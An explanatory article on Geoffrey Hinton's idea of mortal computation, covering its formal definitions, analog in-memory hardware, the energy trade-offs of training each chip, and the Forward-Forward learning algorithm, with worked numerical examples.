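# Geoffrey Hinton's concept of mortal computation in the 2022 Forward-Forward paper

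## What Hinton meant by mortal and immortal computation

Mortal computation is computation whose learned content works only on the physical device that learned it, so the content is lost when the device fails. Geoffrey Hinton introduced the term in December 2022. He contrasted it with immortal computation, the ordinary kind, in which a program or trained network can run on another copy of the hardware and so survive the failure of any single machine. Hinton first presented mortality as worth accepting in exchange for computers that use very little power. Within half a year, he was using the same comparison to argue that digital machines may soon be much more intelligent than people.

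### Neural networks and the two kinds of hardware

A neural network is a mathematical model, loosely patterned on the brain, that consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from other units by the strength of the connection it came through, adds up the products and passes the sum through a non-linear function. The connection strengths are called weights. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, changing them a little at a time until the outputs are good. Everything the network has learned is stored in them. A language model is mostly a very long list of weights plus a fairly short program for combining them.

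A digital computer stores each weight as a pattern of bits and carries out a sequence of simple instructions. Its voltages vary slightly, but the circuits read any voltage in one range as a 1 and any in another as a 0, so small physical differences between two chips don't affect the result. An analog computer represents each number directly as a voltage or current and computes with these varying quantities.

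*Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between digital and analog computing with a quantity that shrinks in proportion to its own size, $\dot{x} = -\lambda x$. The digital program starts at $x = 1$ and repeatedly subtracts $0.01\,\lambda x$. The analog version runs continuously in a circuit built around an integrator, a component that outputs the running total of its input with the sign reversed. The circuit multiplies this output by $\lambda$ and feeds it back into the input, so the voltage traces the solution over time. Slight differences between two integrators cause slight differences in their answers, which the circuit does not round away.

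Exactness allows digital engineers to separate software from hardware. The boundary is the processor's instruction set architecture, which specifies the operations the processor can carry out. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, explains that programming languages and operating systems depend on this specification, and that chips of different size, speed and design can all run the same code if they implement it. The separation also helps programmers. *Concepts and Paradigms for Neuromorphic Programming* (2023) points out that a chip takes many months to design and manufacture, whereas a programmer can design and test an algorithm within a day. The line is harder to draw in machines that exploit physics more directly, because if an engineer changes the configuration of such a machine, one can equally well describe the result as a new program on the same machine or as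 a different machine.

An older experiment by Adrian Thompson shows what can happen when software and hardware are not kept separate. Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate solutions, to wire a reconfigurable chip so that it could tell a high-frequency square wave from a lower-frequency one. The circuit succeeded, but according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), it exploited manufacturing peculiarities of that particular chip and worked only at the temperature of the laboratory. Thompson tried to remove the temperature dependence by putting chips in fridges at different settings, according to Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). The configuration of such a chip is a string of bits that anyone can copy, but a copy of Thompson's had no particular reason to work on another chip of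 the same model.

### The keynote and the paper

Hinton made this kind of dependence a design principle. He presented the idea by video in the closing keynote of the 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference. The keynote marked an award for the image-recognition paper he had published with Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever ten years earlier. VentureBeat's *At NeurIPS 2022, generative AI and LLMs are hot topics* (2022) reported both the "mortal" computers he described and the new paper he released with the talk, on a training method called the Forward-Forward algorithm.

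The published abstract for Hinton's 2022 conference talk, *The Forward-Forward Algorithm for Training Deep Neural Networks*, covers only the training method and its plausibility as an account of the brain's cortex. It does not mention mortality or analog hardware. In the talk itself, according to ZDNet's account, which Benzon (2022) quotes at length, Hinton proposed giving up the separation of hardware and software. He called the alternative mortal computation and said that in it, what a system has learned and the machine it learned it on "are inseparable." He did not expect such machines to replace digital ones, since a bank, for example, would still need to record exactly how much money is in an account. Mortal computers would be for putting a language model like GPT-3 into a toaster for a dollar.

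Hinton's written definition is in section 9 of the paper. In a passage that Kleiner quotes, he wrote that in conventional computing a different physical copy of the hardware can run "the same program or the same set of weights", which makes the knowledge they contain immortal: "The knowledge does not die when the hardware dies". A designer who gives up this immortality can save on energy and manufacturing, and can tolerate "large and unknown variations in the connectivity and non-linearities" of different devices, as Hinton is quoted in TechTalks' *What is the “forward-forward” algorithm, Geoffrey Hinton’s new AI technique?* (2022). A component's non-linearity is the curve that relates its output to its input. A learning procedure then has to find weights for each device separately that make good use of its quirks. These weights "are only useful for that specific hardware instance", so the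 computation they perform "dies with the hardware".

Read strictly, this claim applies only to weights. Suppose that a laboratory builds a thousand analog chips to recognise handwritten digits, using the same circuit plan, training images and learning procedure for each. The plan, images and procedure survive the loss of any chip. But the laboratory cannot copy one chip's weights into another and expect it to recognise digits equally well. Even a complete record of the weights would not help much, because they were right only in combination with the first chip's imperfections. If that chip burns, another has to learn the task afresh or learn to imitate a chip that still works. Hinton again distinguished what is learned from the learning procedure in the abstract of a May 2023 lecture, the Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Two Paths to Intelligence* (2023). There, "the learned knowledge"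 dies with the hardware. The designer must separately supply a learning algorithm that can exploit a device's analog properties without a good model of them.

Engineers have adopted the term in much the same sense. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) defines it as the situation in which each copy of the hardware needs its own parameters. The cases that Ulmann and colleagues describe are less absolute than Hinton's wording. When an engineer trains a network in software and writes the weights into an analog chip, the values the chip holds deviate from the intended ones and accuracy falls, so someone must train or at least fine-tune the network on the chip that will run it. If brief fine-tuning restores the accuracy, much of what the network learned has survived the transfer. The weights may also drift during operation and need periodic recalibration, so they can become inaccurate while the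 device still works.

Ororbia and Friston's *Mortal Computation* (2023) sets criteria that go beyond weights. In it, a computer is mortal only if it has a boundary separating it from its surroundings (which they call a "Markov blanket", a term from statistics), built-in needs that serve its own persistence, a form of homeostasis, a particular scheme of inference and learning that also selects its structure, and hardware and software designed together. A chip that has untransferable weights but does nothing to keep itself going would therefore be mortal by Hinton's definition but not by theirs.

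### Hiesinger's objection

Peter Robin Hiesinger, a neurobiologist and the author of *The Self-Assembling Brain*, thought Hinton's proposal undermined itself. Hinton had written that mortal computation would be feasible only with a learning procedure that can "run efficiently in hardware whose precise details are unknown". Hiesinger told TechTalks that such a procedure "falls back to exactly what Hinton questions", since it is software separate from the hardware it runs on.

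The objection is biological. Genes direct the growth of a brain's connections and the molecular make-up of each synapse. On Hiesinger's account, learning at the synapse begins as a genetically encoded process, before the brain handles any information from the environment, so there is no point at which a finished brain is switched on and starts to learn. The details of the hardware count as unknown only if a theory of learning leaves out the information that development has already put there.

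The objection is correct about the learning procedure. A procedure that works on any chip is immortal, and Hinton's scheme depends on having one. But the definition concerns the weights that the procedure produces, which can be useless on other hardware even if the procedure is portable. The objection applies more strongly to the wording of the keynote, where Hinton talked without qualification of giving up the separation of hardware and software, though he proposed giving up only the separation of hardware from *learned* content. Hiesinger's own example contains a similar split: parents pass on a genome, which directs the building of the next brain, but do not pass on their memories that way. The objection still leaves a doubt about engineering. Evolution shaped the brain's ways of learning together with the tissue that does the learning, so the brain is weak evidence that a general-purpose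 procedure will work on any hardware.

### Kleiner's formal definition and its two readings

Kleiner, a mathematician and philosopher of consciousness, has tried to make the distinction exact. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the class of all computations of any kind. Kleiner calls a computation $c$ immortal if and only if one can build it from some set $c_{\text{ref}}$ of computations in $\mathcal{C}$, called reference computations, by performing them in some order and feeding the results of some into others. All other computations are mortal. The reference computations serve as the instruction set, and any system that can perform $c$ must also be able to perform them. This definition alone excludes very little, since every computation is trivially a combination of itself, so the distinction depends mostly on Kleiner's further assumptions.

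Those assumptions bring in the Turing machine, Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape by following a finite table of rules. A Turing computation is one that such a machine can carry out. Kleiner assumes that every immortal computation is a Turing computation, that every program in an existing programming language is immortal, and that for every Turing computation somebody could write a program. Put end to end, the three assumptions form a circle:

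$$\mathcal{C}_{\text{TM}} \subset \mathcal{P}rog \subset \mathcal{C}_{\text{Imm}} \subset \mathcal{C}_{\text{TM}}$$

The chain starts and ends with the same class, so all the classes in it are the same. This makes "immortal" mean "Turing" and "mortal" mean "non-Turing".

Hinton's definition does not require anything so strong. If an engineer measured one analog chip so closely that a laptop could simulate it, imperfections included, the simulation would be a Turing computation. The weights would still be useless on another chip, which is all the definition requires. But the knowledge could now outlive the chip inside the simulation. This suggests that mortality in Hinton's sense depends on the practical fact that nobody has measured the chip so closely or would find it worth the trouble.

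In a note, Kleiner offers two readings of Hinton. On the epistemic reading, a mortal computation is an ordinary Turing computation that an outside programmer does not fully know. Hinton's emphasis on *unknown* variations in connectivity supports this reading. On the ontic reading, a mortal computation escapes some of the constraints on a Turing machine. It might lack a tape that changes only when the machine writes to it, or its next step might depend on more than its present state. Hinton's remark about the non-linearities of different devices supports this second reading.

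Kleiner correctly takes both readings to be compatible with the assumption that immortal computations are Turing computations. But the rest of the argument rules out the epistemic reading. If every Turing computation is available as a program, and every program is immortal, then no Turing computation is mortal, so nothing is mortal in the epistemic sense. The main theorem therefore depends on the ontic reading. The theorem is that if consciousness is a computation, and some creature that cannot run programs is conscious, then consciousness must be a mortal computation.

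### Can analog hardware go beyond a Turing machine?

Mathematicians have studied what analog machines can compute since 1941, when Claude Shannon modelled one as a network of adders, multipliers, integrators and constants. Olivier Bournez reviews the results in a section of a work by Ulmann and colleagues. The signals that Shannon's machine can generate are solutions of differential equations of the form $y' = p(y)$, where $p$ is a vector of polynomials. To compute a function in the modern sense, the user sets the input as the starting condition and lets an output converge on the answer, becoming more accurate over time. Under that definition, the machine computes exactly the same real functions on a closed and bounded domain as a Turing machine.

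Neural networks whose weights are exact real numbers are an apparent exception. They can in principle solve problems that no Turing machine can, because a single real number has infinitely many digits, which can encode any amount of information. This works only if the network handles all those digits without error. Bournez writes that if the computation must withstand arbitrarily small disturbances, such networks can compute exactly what Turing machines can. *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems* (Blanc and Bournez, 2023) addresses the related question of whether a system that starts in one state will ever reach another. No algorithm can answer this for all systems, but one exists for systems in which the answer is stable under infinitesimal disturbance.

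This is a strong reason to doubt that mortal hardware could compute uncomputable functions. Such hardware normally drifts and is noisy, and a change in room temperature would ruin a computation that depended on the hundredth decimal place of a conductance. However, the equivalence only concerns what a machine can compute. It leaves open how fast or how cheaply the machine can do it, which is where Hinton saw the advantage.

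It also lets one maintain, on the ontic reading, that an analog process is not a Turing computation, as long as one does not expect it to deliver results that a Turing machine could not. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) give the example of bubble sort and merge sort, which produce the same sorted list by different methods. They stress that the classical equivalence proofs match inputs to outputs and do not show that the methods are identical. Kleiner likewise distinguishes the nature of a computation from the computability of a function. Seth, who counts mortal computation among the forms broader than Turing's, allows that a Turing machine might simulate it, but holds that the simulation would be a different computation with no guarantee of being exact.

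However, this difference does not correspond to the one between mortal and immortal computation. A program for a general-purpose analog computer is a diagram of connections between components, and a user can wire up the same diagram on a second machine and get nearly the same answer. The program is therefore portable, even though the process that runs it is non-Turing if any process is. Thompson's circuit is the opposite case, because its configuration consists entirely of bits but is tied to one chip. Kleiner's later commentary on Seth, *Defining Biological Naturalism*, describes Hinton's proposal as made "with industrial applications in mind", and the epistemic reading is enough for that purpose.

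## How analog hardware saves energy by giving up exact copies

A digital processor can spend more time and energy moving a neural network's weights out of memory than doing the arithmetic. Karfakis and Gupta (2026) write in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* that the imbalance is greatest when a machine handles only a few requests at a time, as a household device would. In-memory computing avoids moving the weights because the devices that store them also do the multiplying. Analog hardware is well suited to this, but a weight stored as a physical quantity is never exactly the number the designer intended.

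### Multiplying with a grid of conductances

The usual analog design is a crossbar, a grid of wires with a small device at each crossing. The device may be a memristor, whose conductance a circuit can change with voltage pulses. Conductance measures how easily current flows through the device, and it serves as the weight. *Rapid learning with phase-change memory-based in-memory computing through learning-to-learn* describes how such a grid multiplies. The chip applies the inputs to the rows as voltages. By Ohm's law, the current through each device is its conductance times the voltage. All the devices in a column feed the same wire, where their currents add up by Kirchhoff's current law. The current at the foot of column $j$ is therefore

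$$I_j = \sum_i G_{ij} V_i,$$

which is the weighted sum that a unit in a neural network needs. Every column produces its sum at the same moment, and no weight moves. Conductances cannot be negative, so designers often use two devices per weight and subtract one current from the other.

If a column has two devices set to 50 and 20 microsiemens, applying 0.2 V to the first and 0.1 V to the second produces currents of 10 and 2 microamps, for a total of 12. Suppose the same settings are copied to a second chip, where small manufacturing differences make the real conductances 45 and 24. The same voltages now produce 9 and 2.4 microamps, and the total of 11.4 is 5% too low. If the two voltages are swapped, the first chip gives 9 microamps and the second gives 9.3, which is about 3% too high. No single correction factor can fix both errors. A network passes errors like these from layer to layer,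 so copied weights lose accuracy even when they are copied correctly.

Training on the second chip can remove the error by adjusting the settings until the actual output current matches the target. If that chip's first device always reaches 90% of its setting and its second reaches 120%, training ends near settings of 55.6 and 16.7, which produce real conductances of 50 and 20. With those settings, the first chip delivers 12.8 microamps instead of 12, so the new weights are right only for the second chip.

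*Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks (2026)* calls this chip-in-the-loop training and notes that the learned weights compensate for a chip's fixed errors. They cannot compensate for noise that changes with each reading.

Tolerating the errors keeps the chips small and their power use low. A manufacturer could instead try to build chips precise enough to need no such training, but *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) points out that analog circuits need exponentially more power and area as their precision increases.

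### Hinton's list of gains and costs

Hinton expected that accepting differences between devices would save a great deal of energy and make the hardware cheaper to produce, TechTalks reported in 2022. He thought mortal computation "may be the only option" for running a network with a trillion weights on a few watts. In the keynote, according to the ZDNet account that Benzon reproduces, he suggested using memristors for the weights. He also suggested that manufacturers might "grow" the hardware without knowing exactly how each piece behaves, which would avoid the need for expensive fabrication plants.

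Hinton described the drawbacks that week in an interview with Radical Ventures, an investment firm in which he is an investor. Somebody would have to train each mortal computer separately, from examples, instead of writing a program once and uploading it to a billion of them. He compared this to "having a billion toddlers". The toaster he had described in the keynote would run on a few watts but would be "remarkably stupid" when its owner first got it. Over time it might learn that two-week-old sourdough toasts quickly even when it has just come out of the fridge. Hinton excluded the computers that keep bank accounts, for which an answer 5% off is useless.

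Mortality itself doesn't benefit the owner of the toaster in Hinton's example. The energy savings come from cheap, imprecise parts, and copying is lost because weights fitted to one set of parts don't fit another. If a manufacturer could get the same few watts with weights that copy perfectly, Hinton's argument would give no reason to prefer the mortal version. He didn't present mortality as dangerous either. The drawback he mentioned was that computer scientists dislike losing the convenience of writing a program once. TechTalks, in its account of the 2022 paper, listed copying the same software to millions of computers among the benefits of the digital design. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, again attributed the ability to run many copies to digital computation.

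In *Hinton*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer the gears to ascension (2023) thought that chips of this kind could exceed human intelligence per watt fairly soon, and that this mattered for judging when people might be at risk of losing power to machines. This worry is about efficiency, so it would apply equally to a copyable chip that was just as efficient.

### What it costs to train every device

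Ulmann and colleagues report that inference, the use of a trained network, can account for more than 90% of a machine learning system's energy and cost at scale. Inference happens with every query, whereas training happens rarely. This seems to favour Hinton's trade, because analog hardware saves the most during inference. But the 90% figure assumes that one training run serves many users, and in mortal computation each device must be trained separately.

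Suppose that a million digital devices share one training run and that inference makes up 90% of the total energy. The total is then ten times the training energy, so each device's share is one hundred-thousandth of the training energy. Even a mortal device that used no energy for inference would have to train with no more than this amount to match the digital device's energy use. If inference makes up 99%, the limit rises to one ten-thousandth. So a mortal device cannot simply repeat the digital training run. It needs a way to learn that uses far less energy, or it has to start with most of its knowledge already in place.

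Changing the weights is also slow, and it wears the devices out. According to *Efficient Calibration for RRAM-based In-Memory Computing using DoRA (2025)*, writing and checking one conductance takes about 100 nanoseconds, so rewriting the 25.6 million weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier, takes about 2.56 seconds. At that rate, a trillion weights would take about 28 hours, unless many circuits wrote in parallel. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* puts the devices' lifetime at roughly a million to a billion write cycles. Energy may be less of an obstacle than wear. *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability (2026)* estimates that in optimised devices, the pulses that change the weights use half as much energy as the multiplications over a training run.

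Some rewriting is necessary even without new learning, because conductances drift. Karfakis and Gupta simulated ResNet-50 on phase-change memory, a common storage technology, using an older correction method calibrated once, just after the chip received its weights. Accuracy fell to 7.2% within five days, compared with 76.1% for the digital version.

An analog computer also uses energy to read out its results, so low-energy multiplication alone does not make the whole machine efficient. The current at the foot of a column is analog, and most designs use an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) to turn it into bits before the next step. Ulmann and colleagues describe an "ADC wall", where this conversion takes more energy and area than the analog computation itself. Designers can save energy and area with converters that distinguish fewer levels, but these either cover a wide range and round small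 currents coarsely, or cover a narrow range and cut off large ones. Leaving out the converters between layers would save the most, but the signal would then pass through several layers of noise and device variation without being cleaned up.

Hinton's figure of a few watts for a network with a trillion weights remains a projection. *Physical Foundation Models* reports that the largest chips built from programmable crossbars hold fewer than 100 million weights, so a network that size would need more than ten thousand of these chips.

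### Does the saving require mortality?

The commenter the gears to ascension also doubted that the savings Hinton described depend on mortality. In their view, most of the cost of today's massively parallel chips comes from the wiring that carries data in and out, and computing in memory avoids that cost whether or not two chips are identical. Another commenter, nicky, thought the ability to duplicate a model would outweigh the savings unless mortal hardware was several orders of magnitude cheaper.

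Digital chips provide some evidence for this. *Physical Foundation Models* describes a chip from the startup Taalas with the 8-billion-weight language model Llama 3.1 8B permanently wired into it. The chip reportedly runs the model about ten times as fast as a graphics processor, using about a tenth of the power. Because the circuit is digital, every copy computes the same thing. The chip still has to move intermediate results, which limits the gain. For analog in-memory chips, Karfakis and Gupta cite projections of 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency of Nvidia's A100 processor, provided the model fits on the hardware. That advantage comes from keeping the weights where the arithmetic happens, which does not require each chip to have its own weights.

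 For the objection to succeed, one set of weights also has to work well enough on many imperfect chips.

### One trained network on many imperfect chips

Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues (2025) tested this on real hardware in *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip*. They trained a 16-unit network in software to tell which way an arrow points in an 8-by-8 black-and-white image, and built its weights into the chip as capacitors. They ran 4,078 images through five chips, ten times each, without training any chip individually. The software version was right 98.65% of the time, and the chips averaged 0.84 to 2.18 percentage points lower. Results hardly differed between runs on the same chip. Most errors arose when a unit had to compare two nearly equal voltages, where a small physical deviation could change the result. This is direct evidence that analog weights can still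 work after being copied, though the network was tiny.

Larger networks need more help. In hardware-aware training, engineers train a network digitally while software adds random errors like those of analog chips. Training in place fits the weights to one chip's quirks, whereas hardware-aware training looks for weights that depend on no particular chip's quirks. Büchel and colleagues applied it to two small language models, Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B. For each output channel, they replaced the weights $W$ in the forward calculation with

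$$W_{\text{noisy}} = W + \gamma \max(|W|)\,\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is random noise from a normal distribution and $\gamma$ sets its strength, best at about 0.02 to 0.03. They also clipped the largest weights and trained the network to match the original model's outputs.

They tested the results in simulation, with errors modelled on a real 64-core chip. The untreated models lost an average of 8.0 and 9.8 percentage points across nine benchmarks, and hardware-aware training cut the losses to 3.8 and 4.6. Training also made the copies more alike. Over ten random sets of errors, each of which can stand for a different chip, the spread in Phi-3-mini's score on a school mathematics test shrank from about 8 points to 1. The errors also reduced the share of harmful prompts that the untreated Phi-3-mini refused from 82% to 73%, while the trained version stayed near 81%.

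This training takes about 230 hours on 96 graphics processors for Phi-3-mini, but it happens once for all chips. Each chip still needs calibration of its converters and of the scale and offset of its outputs. Calibration cannot replace the training because it cannot correct random errors, only systematic ones.

Karfakis and Gupta avoid retraining altogether. An array has to fit all its weights into one range of conductances, so a few very large weights squeeze the rest into a small part of it, where the same physical error does more damage. Their method spreads the large values out by rewriting each layer as

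$$Wx = R_{\text{out}}^{\top}\,(R_{\text{out}} W R_{\text{in}}^{\top})\,R_{\text{in}}(x-\mu) + W\mu.$$

The matrices $R_{\text{in}}$ and $R_{\text{out}}$ are rotations, and $\mu$ is the average input. The array stores the product in the first pair of brackets, and digital circuits handle the other steps, which add less than 1% to the number of operations. Without errors, the two sides are exactly equal.

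In a simulation of resistive memory one day after the weights were written, the 14-billion-weight language model Phi-4 scored 27.0% without the method and 72.2% with it, compared with 74.4% in digital form. With 6- and 8-bit converters, vision models came within 4.2 points of digital accuracy and the two largest language models within 4, but smaller language models lost more. After five days without rewriting, the vision models had lost at most another 1.7 points. The converter ranges came from a general model of how the devices drift, not from measurements of the individual chip. If real chips behave like the simulated ones, their weights are nearly immortal in Hinton's sense, because they can be copied to another chip with little loss of accuracy.

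Other engineers do tune each chip, but usually only a small part of it. *Compute-in-Memory Implementation of State Space Models for Event Sequence Processing (2025)* fits a straight line between each column's measured and ideal outputs and uses it to correct errors. *OpenMENA (2025)* keeps the written weights fixed and retrains the biases, the constants that a network adds to its sums, using the physical chip during training. Another option is to keep the main weights fixed and train a small set of additional ones. In *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters (2024)*, this raised the accuracy of an analog Llama 3.1 8B on a reasoning task from 38% to 71%, about 15 points below the digital model. Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, put the additional weights on analog devices too, and accumulate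 small changes until they are large enough to write.

In *Hardware-conscious Software Training for Deep Neural Network Inference Accelerator Chips*, Gao and Ohsawa (2026) train the whole network in software separately for each chip, using the chip's measured voltage offsets. Training in software avoids wearing out the memory devices. They tested the method in a simulation of ten chips, with a very small network that classifies irises. As in mortal computation, each set of weights suits only one chip, but a digital record of the weights remains if the chip fails.

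These results support the objection as far as energy is concerned, because engineers can get much of the efficiency of analog hardware and still copy most of what a network has learned, with a loss of a few points of accuracy. The results are less relevant to hardware that someone might grow. These methods all start from a known circuit with fairly small errors, whereas Hinton wanted to allow large, unknown differences, even in how the parts connect. A list of weights is of little use to a device with different connections, so grown hardware would still need a way to learn that does not depend on knowing how the device works. *Physical Foundation Models* considers analog devices with most of their weights fixed during manufacture, and treats tuning each copy separately as undesirable but acceptable if the advantages are large enough. It also suggests a possible use for the variation, which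 Hinton had asked designers only to tolerate. A digital manager could learn which of thousands of slightly different copies is best at which task.

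## How the Forward-Forward algorithm learns without backpropagation

Backpropagation, the standard training method, traces the error in a network's output back to each weight, which requires an accurate description of every step in between. This makes it poorly suited to hardware that nobody can describe exactly, which has to learn in place. In the Forward-Forward algorithm (FF), which Hinton proposed in the same paper as mortal computation, each layer learns from its own inputs and activities instead of from errors sent back by later layers.

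### What backpropagation needs to know

In the forward pass, layer $l$ multiplies the activities $x_{l-1}$ of the layer before it by its weights $W_l$, and applies a non-linear function $f_l$ to the resulting sums $z_l$. The backward pass then works from the last layer to the first. With $\mathcal{L}$ as the size of the network's error, Spyra (2025), in *Beyond Backpropagation*, writes it as

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_l} = \left(W_{l+1}^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_{l+1}}\right)\odot f_l'(z_l), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_l} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_l}\,x_{l-1}^{\top}.$$

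The first equation sends the next layer's error signal back through that layer's weights and multiplies it, unit by unit, by the slope of each unit's output curve. The second multiplies the result by the layer's inputs, which shows how the error would respond to a small change in each weight. The calculation therefore requires the true weights, the slope of every unit's curve at its operating point, and a record of the activities from the forward pass.

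Backpropagation needs the weights and the slope of each unit's output curve. A digital computer has these exactly, but on an analog chip, the true weights differ from their settings, and each unit has a slightly different output curve. Inaccuracies in a model of the chip multiply as the error signal passes back through the layers. If the model overstates every slope by 10%, the signal that reaches the first of ten layers is about 2.6 times too strong. Real inaccuracies also vary from unit to unit, so some weights will move in the wrong direction.

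Storing activities for backpropagation causes trouble even on well-understood analog hardware. Jaiswal, Datta and Makin (2025) point out in *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* that storing an activity in memory requires digitizing it, so backpropagation adds to the already resource-intensive analog-to-digital conversion.

Hinton wrote that if the forward pass contains a black box, a component whose workings nobody knows, backpropagation is impossible "unless we learn a differentiable model of the black box", as quoted in TechTalks. Engineers build such models, called digital twins. But Guo, Braun and colleagues (2026) warn in *Local learning for stable backpropagation-free neural network training towards physical learning* that small differences between twin and device can compound across layers and destabilise training. The twin also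 needs a conventional computer to run on, which a device that has to keep learning on its own may not have.

### Learning to tell true examples from false ones

FF replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass on different data. A positive example is an image with its correct label written into it, for instance in place of the first few pixels. A negative example is the same image with a wrong label. A layer can't tell the two apart from the image or the label alone, so it must learn which labels go with which images.

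Each layer has a score called goodness, usually the sum of its squared activities, $g = \sum_i h_i^2$. Training raises it for positive data and lowers it for negative data. A threshold $\theta$ turns the score into a probability that the example is real:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(g-\theta)}}.$$

In the version that Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, analyse, each layer minimises $-\log p$ on positive data plus $-\log(1-p)$ on negative data. Suppose that the units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The weight from input $x_j$ to unit $i$ then changes by

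$$\Delta w_{ij} = +2\eta\,(1-p)\,h_i x_j \ \text{ on positive data}, \qquad \Delta w_{ij} = -2\eta\,p\,h_i x_j \ \text{ on negative data},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Apart from $p$, which is one number for the whole layer, the change depends only on the activities at the two ends of the connection.

In a layer with two units and a threshold of 3, real data might produce activities of (1, 2). The goodness is then 1 + 4 = 5, which gives a probability of 0.88 that the data is real. The target is 1, so training raises the weights from inputs with positive values, and it raises the second unit's weights twice as much because that unit is twice as active. If negative data produces activities of (1.5, 0.5), the goodness is 2.5 and the probability is 0.38. The target is 0, so training lowers the weights from inputs with positive values, and it lowers the first unit's weights three times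 as much as the second's.

Both examples are on the correct side of the threshold, but the negative one is only just below it, so it has more influence. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an input of 1 for both examples, the first unit's weight gains 0.024 and loses 0.113, while the second unit's weight gains 0.048 and loses 0.038. Together, the two examples reduce the weight of the unit that responded more to the negative example and slightly increase the weight of the unit that responded more to the positive one.

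A second layer could succeed without learning anything new, just by measuring how strongly the first layer responded. FF prevents this by dividing the first layer's activities by their length before passing them on. In the example, (1, 2) becomes (0.45, 0.89) and (1.5, 0.5) becomes (0.95, 0.32). Both now have a length of 1, so the second layer has to learn from the pattern of activity.

Spyra explains that the network classifies a new image by running once with each possible label and choosing the label with the highest total goodness. Classifying an image of a digit therefore takes ten passes, one for each possible digit.

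FF removes most of backpropagation's requirements, but its update rule still assumes that an active unit's output curve has a slope of 1, which may be wrong on a chip whose curves are unknown. This error does much less harm than in backpropagation because it stays within the layer. As long as a unit's output increases with its input, a wrong slope changes the size of a step but not whether the weight goes up or down. FF also doesn't need a description of anything between the layers, so an engineer can put a black box there. Guo, Braun and colleagues note that Momeni and colleagues trained acoustic, microwave and optical systems this way, though a digital processor still calculated the goodness and trained the adjustable layers.

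### Accuracy and cost in software

Hinton's first test of the Forward-Forward algorithm (FF) in 2022 used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a network with four layers of 2,000 units each. TechTalks reported an error rate of 1.36% after 60 epochs, or passes through the training data. Backpropagation takes about 20 epochs to match this. With the learning rate doubled, FF reached 1.40% in 40 epochs. Hinton wrote that FF "does not generalize quite as well" on several of his toy problems, so he thought it unlikely to replace backpropagation where power use is not a concern. He also left open how well FF would work in large networks.

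The gap with backpropagation was larger on harder images. *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* (Chen, 2026) reports that Hinton's original algorithm reached about 59% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. That was about 35 points below backpropagation in convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. Later FF-type methods have closed most of that gap. Chen's own reached 91.79%, compared with 93.73% for backpropagation in the same network. However, the gap for a second version of Chen's method was 2.40 points on CIFAR-10 but 5.93 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

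In *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning*, Jiang, Al-Hashimi and Xu (2026) reached 73.01% accuracy on ImageNet-100, another dataset with a hundred classes but larger photographs. Accuracy rose to 83.98% when they allowed backpropagation inside blocks of layers. Full backpropagation was 3.6 points more accurate than this hybrid and more than 14 points more accurate than training each layer separately. The hybrid matched backpropagation on Tiny ImageNet with 54.48%, but that result depends on the network used, and *Forward-Only Convolutional Neural Networks with Learnable Channel-Class Assignment* (2026) reports 61.8% for conventional backpropagation on the same dataset.

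These newer methods are also less like Hinton's than their names suggest. In Chen's image networks and those of Jiang and colleagues, each layer learns to predict the correct class directly, without negative data. Their results are evidence that layers can learn separately, but they only indirectly support comparing true examples with false ones.

Wu and colleagues propose two reasons why FF does worse in deeper networks. First, all the layers learn at once, so each layer has to learn from inputs that keep changing as earlier layers change. Their proof gives only an upper limit on the resulting error, but in their experiments training progressed quickly and then leveled off. Second, they find that deeper layers tend to represent different inputs in increasingly similar ways, so extra layers contribute little. Backpropagation avoids this because each layer receives error signals that still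 differ between examples.

Leaving out the backward pass does not make training more efficient on digital hardware. According to *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation* (2025), FF came within 0.01 to 1.10 points of backpropagation on simple networks but used 4.1 to 6.3 times as much energy. Its memory advantage is also small in practice. On a graphics processor with 8 GB of memory, Chen found that backpropagation needed 4.18 GB if it handled each batch in two halves, while FF needed 7.90 GB. The argument for FF therefore depends on hardware where a backward pass is inefficient or impossible.

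### Forward-only learning on memristors

Renaudineau and colleagues tested FF on such hardware in *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability*. The task was to tell apart photographs of brown bears, sloth bears, polar bears and giant pandas. A conventional image network, pretrained digitally and running in software, reduced each photograph to 32 numbers, which two layers of memristor weights used to classify it. Each weight was the difference between two conductances. The arrays had up to 8,064 devices.

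The updates were crude. Software used the algorithm to calculate the change to each weight and ignored small changes. For each remaining change, the chip applied one pulse of less than 1 V, which slightly lowers a device's conductance. A pulse to one device of the pair reduces the weight, and a pulse to the other increases it. The effect of a pulse varied, and the team kept even the devices that responded erratically. It trained one layer at a time because random changes in one layer disturbed learning in the other.

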